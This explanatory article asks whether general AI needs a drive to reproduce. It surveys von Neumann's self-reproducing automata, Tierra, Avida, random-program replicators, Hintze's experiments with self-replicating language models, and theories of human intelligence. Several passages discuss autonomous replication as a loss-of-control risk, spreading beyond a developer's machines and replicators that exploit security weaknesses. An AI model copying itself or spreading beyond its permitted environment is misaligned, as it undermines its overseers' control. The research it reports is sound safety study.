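# The drive to reproduce in artificial general intelligence: whether it is needed and what risks it carries

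## What a drive to reproduce is

A drive to reproduce is a lasting motive that pushes an animal, in many different situations, toward acts that tend to produce offspring. In people it appears as sexual desire, attachment to a partner and the wish to look after children. Every known intelligent animal descends from a long line of animals that reproduced, and many have such motives. Engineers build AI systems, so these systems have no parents or childhood, but as software they are very easy to copy. This has led researchers to ask what, if anything, reproduction has to do with machine intelligence.

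Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, rather than a single task such as translation. Researchers disagree on the exact definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires a system to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for this using the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do more or less any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly on the ground that human thinking is not general.

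Neither definition mentions offspring or motives, but some accounts of life include reproduction. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), a founding text of evolutionary psychology, defines a living thing as one that produces new systems that can also reproduce. A machine without offspring might therefore not count as alive, but it could still be intelligent.

### Reproducing, copying and wanting

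Reproduction is the making of a new individual that resembles its maker and can itself make more. Photocopying doesn't qualify, because the copied sheets can't make more sheets. Self-replication is reproduction that produces an exact or nearly exact copy. A bacterium self-replicates when it splits into two nearly identical cells. Human parents reproduce without self-replicating, since their children only resemble them. Propagation is a looser word for any spread of a system or its traits. If one chatbot picks up another's turns of phrase because its developers trained it on the other's output, those phrases have propagated, even though nobody copied the model.

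Biologists and philosophers also use the term "replicator" for anything that is copied, whether by its own workings or by its surroundings, and whose features affect how often this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) recounts that Richard Dawkins introduced the word in the 1970s to generalize the idea of a gene. DNA needs elaborate molecular machinery to be copied, and no biologist believes otherwise, although some critics took Dawkins to mean that a strand on a glass slide might start copying itself. Organisms also depend on things outside themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that no known organism builds itself from scratch: people need a mate and essential amino acids, and a virus needs a host cell that does nearly everything for it. An AI system's dependence on computers and electricity that it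 did not make is therefore no reason to say that it cannot replicate.

Copying an AI model usually means copying a file that holds its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A model self-replicates when it starts a second running copy of itself. Some companies keep the weights of their models secret (closed models), while others publish them for anyone to download (open-weight models). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

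A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to get something else, as a commuter wants to catch a bus. A drive is a standing push toward some kind of outcome, and an agent can have one without knowing where it leads, as a hungry baby wants to eat but knows nothing about nutrition. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an online essay, distinguishes curiosity as something people value for itself from the drive that evolved because it was useful, and from useful behaviours such as following up surprises. A machine could show these behaviours without having the drive or valuing curiosity for itself. Similarly, a machine could reproduce without having a drive to do so or valuing reproduction for itself.

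### Four things that come apart

A system can want to reproduce, be able to reproduce, reproduce as a means to something else, or undergo selection among its copies. Each of these can occur without some or all of the others. They are easy to treat as one thing because they usually go together in animals.

A virus has no brain or desires, but it can multiply enormously in the right cell. Its ability to reproduce depends on how its structure fits the machinery around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls such things "scaffolded" reproducers, meaning that another entity, or a larger unit they belong to, reproduces them.

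A couple using contraception are in the opposite position. They have a sex drive and can reproduce, but they deliberately prevent pregnancy, even though the drive evolved because it led to reproduction.

Copying can also be a mere tool. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions on a computer, has to check a million documents by morning. It starts fifty copies of itself, divides the work among them and shuts them down when they finish. The agent did copy itself, and on purpose, but it would have dropped the idea at once if a faster search program had been available. (An argument dating from 2008 holds that copying would be a useful means to a great many goals.)

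Finally, software can spread because people like it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes OpenClaw and its derivatives, a family of programs for running AI agents, as the fastest-growing open source projects in history. Users and programmers do the copying, so the software needs neither a wish to spread nor the ability to copy itself. It does need features that people find useful, and versions with more of those features will tend to end up on more machines. Dog breeders have long done something similar by choosing which animals have puppies, and biologists call the result domestication.

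AI researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when instructed, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do without instruction. If a model copies its weights to another machine on request, that shows a capability. It doesn't show that the model would do so unasked, and showing that it has a drive to reproduce would take still more evidence. A model's download count, however large, is evidence about the people who download it, not about whether the model has such a drive.

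### What animals want instead

Animals for the most part do not want descendants, even though natural selection favours whatever leaves the most of them. Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection shaped mechanisms in the brain over many generations, and those mechanisms produce behaviour by reacting to the animal's current surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides think that if these mechanisms involve goals at all, the goals are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They doubt that any computational system could work by pursuing the goal of having as many offspring as possible. An animal can tell that it is cold or that its infant is crying, but it cannot count its great-grandchildren while it can still affect their number.

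In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker uses human behaviour to dispute the view, held by some biologists in the 1970s, that people strive to spread their genes. He points out that people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy, which would make little sense if their aim were to multiply. On his account, people want sex, friends, health and children. In the small foraging bands in which humans lived for most of their history, acting on those wants led to descendants often enough. Modern contraception broke that link, but people still want the same things. He also argues that birds that mate outside the pair are trying to have sex and are not planning to have chicks.

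Pinker states this strongly, and Tooby and Cosmides themselves note that some of their colleagues somewhat disagree. Many people do want children and plan carefully for them, but that is different from wanting as many descendants as possible. Parents who want two children and stop at two have what they wanted.

In an animal, "the drive to reproduce" refers to a set of motives that together used to produce offspring. In a machine, it could mean a wish for more copies of itself, or a similar set of motives, with attachment, care for the young and interest in a mate. These are very different things to build, and a machine could have either without the other.

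### Raising a child and copying a file

Human reproduction is unusually social. It takes two parents, and the child then cannot feed itself for many years. Human mothers also have children closer together than other great apes do, so a mother often has several dependent children at once and needs help, as *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women* explains. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* reports that mothers do not raise children alone in any culture, and that among the South American hunter-gatherers whom Hill and Hurtado studied, a husband and wife could not find enough food for themselves and their children without help from others. Others also help to care for infants. According to studies summarized in *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, someone other than the mother responded to nearly half of the recorded bouts of infant crying among the !Kung of southern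 Africa, sometimes together with her, and other carers held newborns 85% of the time in the first days of life among the Hadza of Tanzania. The mix of care varies between peoples, and *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which compared over 500 hours of caregiving in two African hunter-gatherer groups, cautions against sorting societies into "mother-centered" and "cooperative". Meanwhile, children learn to speak, to find food and to get on with others from the people who look after them and from other children. Several theories hold that this arrangement helped to make humans intelligent.

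Copying a model's weights requires no partner and no childhood, and the copy starts with everything the original learned in training. A comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* illustrates the difference with kittens. A kitten has to play at pouncing because nobody can copy a trained adult cat's brain into its skull, so each generation of cats starts again from very little. A robot cat could receive the finished network at the factory and would need only a short adjustment to its particular body. The comment treats play as a way around a limit on biological brains, not as something every mind must go through.

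This holds for copies, and less obviously for the original. A copied model needs no upbringing, but someone had to train the first model, and a language model learns from enormous quantities of text written by people who had parents and teachers. That training may or may not be equivalent to an upbringing.

A copy also needs expensive hardware to run on. Hintze thinks the size of a current large model would make its secret spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that.

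### Natural selection in three conditions

Natural selection can begin among things that reproduce even if no one intends it. It requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit at least some of the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) states these conditions in general form and shows that selection does not depend on genes or any other particular mechanism of inheritance. It also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Selection occurs between two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use, as long as one divides faster.

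If one strain in his example doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30, a single cell of each will have become eight cells of the fast strain and four of the slow one after an hour. After ten hours, if the nutrients in the broth last, the fast strain will outnumber the slow one by 1,024 to 1, even though no cell has harmed another.

Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the simplest general formula. If type A makes up a share p of the population, and individuals of types A and B leave on average W_A and W_B offspring, then A's share in the next generation is

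p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B)

If each step is one hour, W_A is 8 and W_B is 4, so a fast strain that starts as half the population makes up two thirds of it after one hour and four fifths after two. The formula assumes that every type copies itself exactly, but real inheritance is less exact. Godfrey-Smith shows that the three conditions do not always produce change. If tall individuals have more offspring, but those offspring tend to be a little shorter than their parents, the two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged.

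Natural selection can act even on molecules. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied RNA with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Occasional copying errors produced variants. When the researchers added a chemical that hindered copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled in one minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and it had no desire to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides conclude more generally that Darwin's logic would apply equally to self-reproducing robots if changes could pass from one generation to the next.

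That proviso matters for AI because an exact copy passes on no changes. Copy fidelity is the share of offspring that are exact copies of their parent. Ordinary copying of a weight file has a fidelity of 100%, and Hintze points out that a model that reproduces only in this way does not evolve, however many copies it makes. In his experiments, very small language models had to rebuild their offspring by training them, which introduced errors. Of one model's 20 offspring, 14 were exact copies, a fidelity of 70%. Variation can also come from people, who retrain the models they download and modify the programs around them. How far AI systems already meet the three conditions has been disputed since 2023.

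### The two questions

One question about how minds develop is whether an artificial system needs a drive to reproduce, or the attachments and upbringing that go with reproduction in humans, to become generally intelligent. Every example of general intelligence in nature had that history, but all of them are animals, which had no other way of coming into existence.

The other question is what is dangerous about systems that copy themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term autonomous replication for a model's ability to independently create and maintain copies of itself. The basic worry it describes is that an agent that spreads beyond its developer's computers becomes harder to control. A system could spread because it wanted copies, because copies helped with some other task, or because the versions that happened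 to spread were the ones still running. As the virus shows, the question about danger would remain even if intelligence did not require a drive to reproduce.

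## Machines and programs that reproduce without wanting to: from 1948

Speculation about machines that reproduce goes back at least to 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler described levers, wedges and pulleys as the earliest forms of mechanical life and asked what their descendants would mean for the human race. He expected machines to need people for "the reproduction and education of their young", and he hoped that this dependence would make them treat people kindly.

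### Von Neumann's machine

John von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) explains in detail how a machine could make another of its own kind without such help. Von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer, presented the idea in lectures from 1948 on. After von Neumann died, Arthur Burks put the book together from his 1949 lectures and an unfinished manuscript.

The lectures start from the puzzle of how a machine could reproduce itself. Living things routinely have offspring as complicated as themselves, and organisms have become more complicated over many generations. But a machine tool seems to be more complicated than the parts it makes, because it has to contain both a full description of the part and rules for making it. If that held for all machines, each generation would be simpler than the one before, and no machine could reproduce itself.

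Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. In the version that Burks reconstructed from lectures of June 1948, there were eight kinds: four that handled signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device for joining things and a device for cutting them. The machine identifies each part that bumps into it and fits the ones it needs into place. Its instructions take the form of a chain of girders, in which a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. The scheme has four components:

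- A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
- A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- A description, written φ(X), specifies some machine X.

The machine can reproduce if the description specifies the machine itself, φ(A + B + C). The controller first has the copier turn this description into two. It then has the constructor build a new A + B + C, which uses up one description, attaches the other to the new machine, and releases them together. The offspring is a complete machine with its own instructions and can repeat the cycle. Burks points out that this leaves the parent without instructions. If the copier instead turns the description into three at the start, parent and offspring end up with one each.

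The machine uses the description twice, once by interpreting it as instructions and once by copying it as a string of marks. This avoids an endless regress, in which a plan that had to include a plan of itself would also have to include a plan of that plan, and so on. The description covers only A, B and C, and the copier gives the offspring a copy of it. Copying the machine directly would be harder, because its parts connect in all directions, whereas the description is a simple line. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, although von Neumann gave these lectures several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

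Von Neumann's machine needs no motive to reproduce. It reproduces because of how its components fit together and because its surroundings supply the parts. The constructor, the copier and the controller cannot reproduce separately, and von Neumann stresses that the controller has no creative ability. It only triggers the other two, ties things together and cuts them apart. No component keeps track of how many copies exist or looks for another method if the parts run out.

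The machine could also evolve. If any further device D is added to both the machine and its description, the machine will produce a D along with every copy of itself. A random change to the description of D gives the offspring an altered D, which they pass on, while a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves them sterile. Von Neumann thought that self-reproduction should include this capacity for heritable mutation, partly because growing crystals would otherwise qualify. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, he was interested in reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex machines that could solve real problems.

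He resolved the puzzle by proposing that complexity has a threshold. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only machines simpler than itself, while one above the minimum can make machines that are equally complex or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but said that he had no good estimate and that nobody yet knew how to measure complication.

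That number depends heavily on what counts as a part and on what the machine must do. Von Neumann's constructor can build anything that someone can describe to it, which a critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Christopher Langton showed in 1984 that far simpler patterns, small loops on a grid of cells, can reproduce. The self-replicating programs of the 1990s needed only dozens of instructions, since the computer that ran them did the rest. Getting copied is thus much easier than the figure of millions suggests. Whether complexity then grows is a separate question, which von Neumann wanted to answer but thought had to be stated more precisely first.

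### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist, approached the question by letting programs evolve. One reason for his project, *Tierra*, according to a summary of it, was that evolution is the only process with a proven ability to produce intelligence. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a single program of 80 instructions that he wrote to do nothing except copy itself. He released it into a simulated computer, also named Tierra, with room for 60,000 instructions.

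The system gave each program a short turn on the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, it began to delete programs, starting with the oldest and most error-prone. It also introduced mistakes, including one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no goal and kept no score. Programs that copied themselves faster, or escaped deletion for longer, left more copies. None had anything like a wish to reproduce, unlike the simulated agents that some other researchers have given such a motive.

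Parasites soon appeared, usually within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case that Ray traced, a single mutation altered a marker inside an 80-instruction program, which then measured its own length as 45. It copied only the first 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring could reproduce only by running the copying routine of an intact program nearby. Ray had not designed any parasites, but his rules allowed them, because programs could read and run each other's instructions, though not overwrite them.

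The parasites did no direct harm to their hosts, but they competed with them for memory and processor time, and their shorter length gave them the advantage. When they became too common, few of them had a host within reach, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant, but a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites then appeared, which captured the processor of any parasite that used their routine, so that the parasite spent its turns copying them instead. They drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind appeared next, followed by "cheaters" of 27 instructions that exploited this cooperation.

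Parasites kept communities more varied. With mutation switched off, Ray ran 20 sizes of host together, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he added one kind of parasite to the same mixture, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

Ray's archive of Tierra programs eventually held over 29,000 distinct self-replicators. This was real evolution with no one steering it, but it produced only different ways to get copied, because Tierra rewarded nothing else. Some programs were shorter or faster, and others exploited their neighbours. Ray took as his model the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and wrote that his results fell far short of it. Two communities died out after their programs had grown to about ten times their original length, probably because such long programs picked up too many errors to copy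 themselves accurately.

Partly as a precaution, Ray kept his programs inside a simulated computer, where they were only data. Programs that evolved in the language of real machines might turn into viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate.

### Avida and the value of halfway stages

Avida, a later and similar system, gave programs something to do besides copying themselves. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether selection can build a complicated ability out of simpler ones. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A new copy of this original program had 0.225 mutations on average. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its parent, so the population stayed the same size.

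A program received extra processor time, which let it reproduce faster, if it correctly performed any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The easiest operation doubled its processor time. The hardest, EQU, marks every position where two strings agree, and it multiplied the time by 32. The programs had only one logical instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, coordinated with steps that store and move the intermediate results. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

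Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. When all nine operations were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, even though they tried more variants, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. Another 360 populations received no reward for one or two of the simpler operations, and 124 of them still evolved EQU. Populations therefore needed rewards for some simpler operations to evolve EQU, but not for any particular one.

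In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps of genetic change, 18 of which were harmful when they occurred. One of the most harmful, immediately before EQU appeared, destroyed the program's ability to perform a simpler operation and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the program that had first performed EQU, that program lost the ability to perform EQU.

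The most relevant result for whether intelligence needs reproduction is that none of the 50 populations evolved EQU when the steps toward it went unrewarded, even though their programs reproduced, mutated and competed for thousands of generations. Reproduction is evidently not sufficient for a complex ability. Avida cannot settle whether it is necessary, since every program in it reproduced. EQU is also a very modest ability compared with general intelligence. It is impressive that blind variation produced it in other runs, but an ordinary processor compares two strings almost instantly, while general intelligence means coping with tasks that nobody listed in advance.

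### Replicators from random programs

People wrote the first replicators for Tierra and Avida. Other researchers have looked for replicators that no one wrote. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found some by random search in the 1990s. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in *Computational Life* (2024).

In one experiment, a computer's memory held 131,072 random strings of 64 characters. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the two halves. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were working instructions. The experiment started without a self-replicating program and did not reward any behavior. Even so, self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

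Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs keep rewriting themselves and each other. Luck at the start does not explain the takeovers, because only 3 of 1,000 runs had one within 128 rounds, whereas a replicator planted by hand took over in 22% of runs of that length. Random mutation was not the main cause either, since about half the runs without any mutation ended in a takeover.

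A follow-up from the same Google team has corrected part of that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that recognises a single replicator, so they could time its first appearance separately from its takeover. When programs rewrote each other in pairs, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing them so that about half of the characters were working instructions took only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though it allows one to spread. The success of random search depends on how the researchers set it up. When they changed a few characters at a time and chose the new ones with equal probability, the search took 200 million programs or more.

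Some languages produced no replicators. In one with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 characters long, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant with a 25-character replicator either. Replicators planted in either language often took over quickly. By contrast, in a language where a single character can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. Replicators seem to arise by accident only where very short ones are possible. A trained language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, so these results give no reason to expect one to arise by accident.

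### Language models that train their offspring

A language model can, however, reproduce if someone gives it a suitable description of itself. Hintze, of Dalarna University in Sweden, tested several ways of doing this in November 2026. A model cannot normally read its own weights, so his first method used von Neumann's solution. The description, which he calls the genome, is a text of about 1,800 characters. When run as a program, it sets up a new model and trains it on that same text, so that the model learns to recite the genome.

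The environment, which he calls "the box", then prompts the new model with the words "Let there be life!" The model writes out the genome, the box runs it, and the cycle starts again. As in the earlier systems, the models do not act on any wish to reproduce. They respond to a prompt, and the box carries out much of the rest of the process. The box also blocks their access to the network and to each other's files.

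Mutations occur because language models choose each character according to probabilities and occasionally produce a wrong one. Hintze followed a model of about 1.2 million weights, tiny by current standards, for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. None of the inexact copies produced a working model, because almost any error breaks a program. He then added filler text to the genome, and a mutation in the filler did no damage. All 20 offspring of the mutant inherited the mutation, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

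Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the original genome under Hintze's direction. Hintze also gave other models a description of the box and asked each to write a genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models, but none of the 18 smaller models he ran on his own machines did. These results are evidence that some models can write such a genome when asked, but they don't show whether any would tend to do so unasked.

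### Selection among language models

To see whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze built a deliberately bad one, with a copy fidelity of only 5.5%, and started a population of 100. Each model received the same budget of computation, B. Its own training used up an amount C, and each offspring cost a fixed amount R out of what remained. The number of offspring was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down, or zero if training used up the whole budget.

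With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, all in trillions of arithmetic operations, the ancestor had enough for 24.4 offspring, so it produced 24. The box pooled the offspring of all the models and drew the next 100 models from them at random.

Only 2 of the ancestor's 24 offspring were exact copies. A mutant that appeared in generation 2 took more resources to train (18.5) and so had only 21 offspring, but 12 of them were exact copies, and it spread. A second mutation, in generation 3, reduced that figure to 14.5, which allowed 25 offspring, 21 of them exact. After 16 generations the average fidelity was 92%, and all 88 working models in the population had inherited both mutations. The population had nearly died out earlier, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked for three generations.

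In an earlier population, Hintze had picked the parents of each generation by how few resources their training used, without regard to whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its model, and so used almost no resources, received 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18. A sterile mutant in the wild leaves no descendants, however fast it is, but this mutant took over because the rule for choosing parents ignored whether offspring could reproduce.

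Better copying did not make the models more capable. In one line of descent, Hintze selected for efficient and accurate copying, and the resources needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The model lost its attention layer, which language models use to relate different parts of a text to each other. It only had to recite one fixed text and didn't need the layer for that. Another line started with 100 facts in its genome and could answer questions about all of them, but selection did not favour this knowledge. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

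A third line played a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for high scores, and after 107 steps, or 75 minutes on one graphics processor, the line played perfectly. As in Avida, abilities evolved when they were rewarded, and selection for copying alone favoured whatever took the fewest resources to copy.

### Copying weights exactly

Training every offspring from scratch takes a lot of computation, while copying a file of weights takes almost none, so Hintze also tried models that copy their own weights with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, on the same block-catching game. On average, the working models improved from 50% correct to between 57% and 60%, then stopped improving. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated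 faster than selection removed them.

Twelve populations at that rate survived by no longer mutating. In each, a two-character error had disabled the step that changed the weights, so every later child was identical to its parent. Such a line has an immediate advantage because none of its children are defective mutants. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving identical children a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that trial died out. He leaves open whether a better design could keep mutating without breaking down.

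The frozen populations had ended up copying themselves exactly, which is how AI models are ordinarily copied. Exact copying allows replication but not evolution, because the copies do not vary. If a model makes a thousand exact copies of itself, some may spread further than others because they landed on better machines, but their descendants will be no better at spreading.

Selection could still act on differences between the original models, but new kinds of model would have to come from another source, such as people retraining an existing one.

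### Teaching a child

Hintze's last experiment used one of the smallest real language models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open-weight model with 600 million weights. It was too small to write a genome, so he first trained it to recite one. This parent model then generated a large amount of text, and a child model with random initial weights learned to match the parent's predictions on that text. With 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), this took about two days on a professional chip, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long.

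The child learned to copy the genome almost perfectly but picked up much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured this on seven standard tests, using the share of the parent's margin over chance that the child achieved:

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

Suppose that guessing gets 25% of the answers right, the parent gets 70% and the child gets 40%. The child is then 15 points above chance and the parent 45, so the child has recovered one third of the parent's lead over guessing. The real child achieved about that on average over the seven tests. More training would help, but it is unclear how much. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.41, but a straight line that keeps rising fits the data as well. Computing time is also an obstacle, since Hintze estimates that producing 100 children with five times as much training text each would occupy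 a consumer graphics card for about four and a half years.

The table summarizes the five ways of reproducing that Hintze compares.

| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights exactly | All the weights | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Training offspring from a genome | The genome | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model | Selection improves copying, and a rewarded task |
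| Copying the weights with random changes | The weights | The random changes | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | The genome and part of the knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Days of computing | Genome nearly exact, knowledge only in part |
| Copying the weights and training the copy further | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | One round of further training | Not tested |

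The last of these looks the most practical for a large model, because the copy would start with everything its parent knew and could still vary. Hintze suggests this would be closer to Lamarck's idea of evolution than Darwin's, since offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. As far as he knows, nobody has built a system in which such training texts are inherited, mutate and undergo selection. For now, he sees more reason to watch the tiny models, which anyone can evolve cheaply. He thinks it is already possible to evolve a small replicator that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

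## Human intelligence and social reproduction: theories since 1976

Selection for copying alone favoured shorter programs in Ray's Tierra and simpler language models in Hintze's experiments. Human reproduction is harder, because people have to get on with a group, attract a partner and keep a helpless child alive for years, usually with help from others. Since 1976, researchers have argued that each of these tasks helped make humans intelligent.

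### Living in groups

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey started by asking why apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories when he knew of no case in which a wild ape had needed such reasoning to survive. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do use tools, but they seem to learn the techniques by trial and error or by imitation.

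Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, proposed that the hard problems an animal faces come from other members of its group. An animal in a complex society gains from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring others within it. It has to plan ahead, as in chess, against opponents who change their tactics in response. If cleverer animals do better socially and so leave more offspring, the next generation is cleverer on average and its members face cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and expected it to stop when settling social disputes took up too much time.

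The best-known evidence comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), which showed that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Extending the trend to humans gives a group of about 150. Later work has weakened this evidence. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared over 140 species and found that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Piantadosi and Kidd also object, in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (2016), that many animals lived in groups long before humans did and none became as intelligent.

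### Choosing mates and sharing care

Geoffrey Miller's *The Mating Mind* (2000) compares the human mind to a peacock's tail. A large share of an animal's genes help build its brain, so harmful mutations are likely to show in how well it works. Miller argues that wit, music and storytelling let people judge each other's genetic quality, and that those who displayed these abilities well attracted better mates. This would explain why people have talents that seem to do little for survival.

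People say they want intelligent partners. In *International preferences in selecting mates* (1990), Buss and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 people in 33 countries, and both sexes ranked intelligence near the top. But people may not choose the partners they say they want. Driebe and colleagues tested this with videos and speed dates in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive in videos and live interactions* (2021). Women could judge men's intelligence to some extent, but they were not more attracted to men who scored higher on intelligence tests.

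The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy emphasizes the shared care of infants among hunter-gatherers. Other great ape mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), Hrdy argues that once human mothers began to rely on helpers, babies had to win the attention of several people, whose commitment varied, and that babies who were better at reading faces and intentions received more care and survived more often.

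Burkart and colleagues supported part of this in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014). They gave 15 primate species a task in which one animal could deliver food to others but get none itself. The more a species shared the care of its young, the more often its members delivered food. Marmosets did well, but they have small brains and are not especially clever for monkeys. Shared care therefore seems to explain people's willingness to help better than it explains their intelligence. Hrdy's claim is mainly about mutual understanding, which she thinks arose before the largest human brains.

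### Helpless infants and clever parents

The University of Rochester's *Did human-like intelligence evolve to care for helpless babies?* contrasts giraffe calves, which can walk and even flee from predators within hours of birth, with human babies, which can't hold up their own heads. Piantadosi and Kidd think this helplessness and human intelligence increased each other during human evolution, and they built a mathematical model to show how.

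In the first step, larger brains force earlier birth. Each child's head grows along a fixed curve toward its adult size, so a species with larger adult heads has larger heads at every age. If g is the radius of the head at birth and V is a limit of 5.48 cm, typical of human newborns, the model gives

P(surviving birth) = 1 / (1 + e^(g − V))

A baby whose head is at the size limit has an even chance of surviving birth. A head one centimetre smaller raises the chance to 73%, and one centimetre larger lowers it to 27%. Real births are much safer, but the formula is meant to show only the direction of the effect, which is that babies with large heads survive more often if they are born sooner.

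The second step is that earlier birth makes infants more helpless. A child born earlier takes more months, M, to mature, and it could die in any of them.

In the third step, helpless infants select for more intelligent parents. If I is the parents' intelligence and γ stands for how dangerous childhood is, then

P(surviving childhood) = e^(−M·γ / I)

Piantadosi and Kidd set γ at 0.4 and, to model survival simply, use head radius as a stand-in for intelligence. In this model, a child that needs ten months to mature has a 62% chance of surviving if its parents are at the human value of 8.4, and a 39% chance if they are at half that. If the child needs fifteen months, the chances fall to 49% and 24%. The more intelligent parents then have twice as many surviving children as the others, up from about 1.6 times as many. Selection therefore favours intelligence more strongly when infants are more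 helpless, and this leads to larger brains, which start the cycle again.

Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations. Populations that already had fairly large brains and early births moved toward ever larger brains and earlier births. Others moved the opposite way. Something else must therefore have brought human ancestors to the point where the loop could start, and Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that it was one of the environmental pressures in older theories. They also had to assume that mutations affecting brain size nearly always affected intelligence.

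Piantadosi and Kidd then compared 23 genera of non-human primates, using the age of weaning as a measure of how long infants stay helpless. Genera that weaned later tended to score higher on tests of adult intelligence. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.62, which means that in about 81% of pairs of genera, the one that weaned later also scored higher. The link remained after they allowed for how closely the genera are related. They also controlled for 18 measures of brain and body size, one at a time, and weaning age stayed statistically significant in all but two cases, which were borderline.

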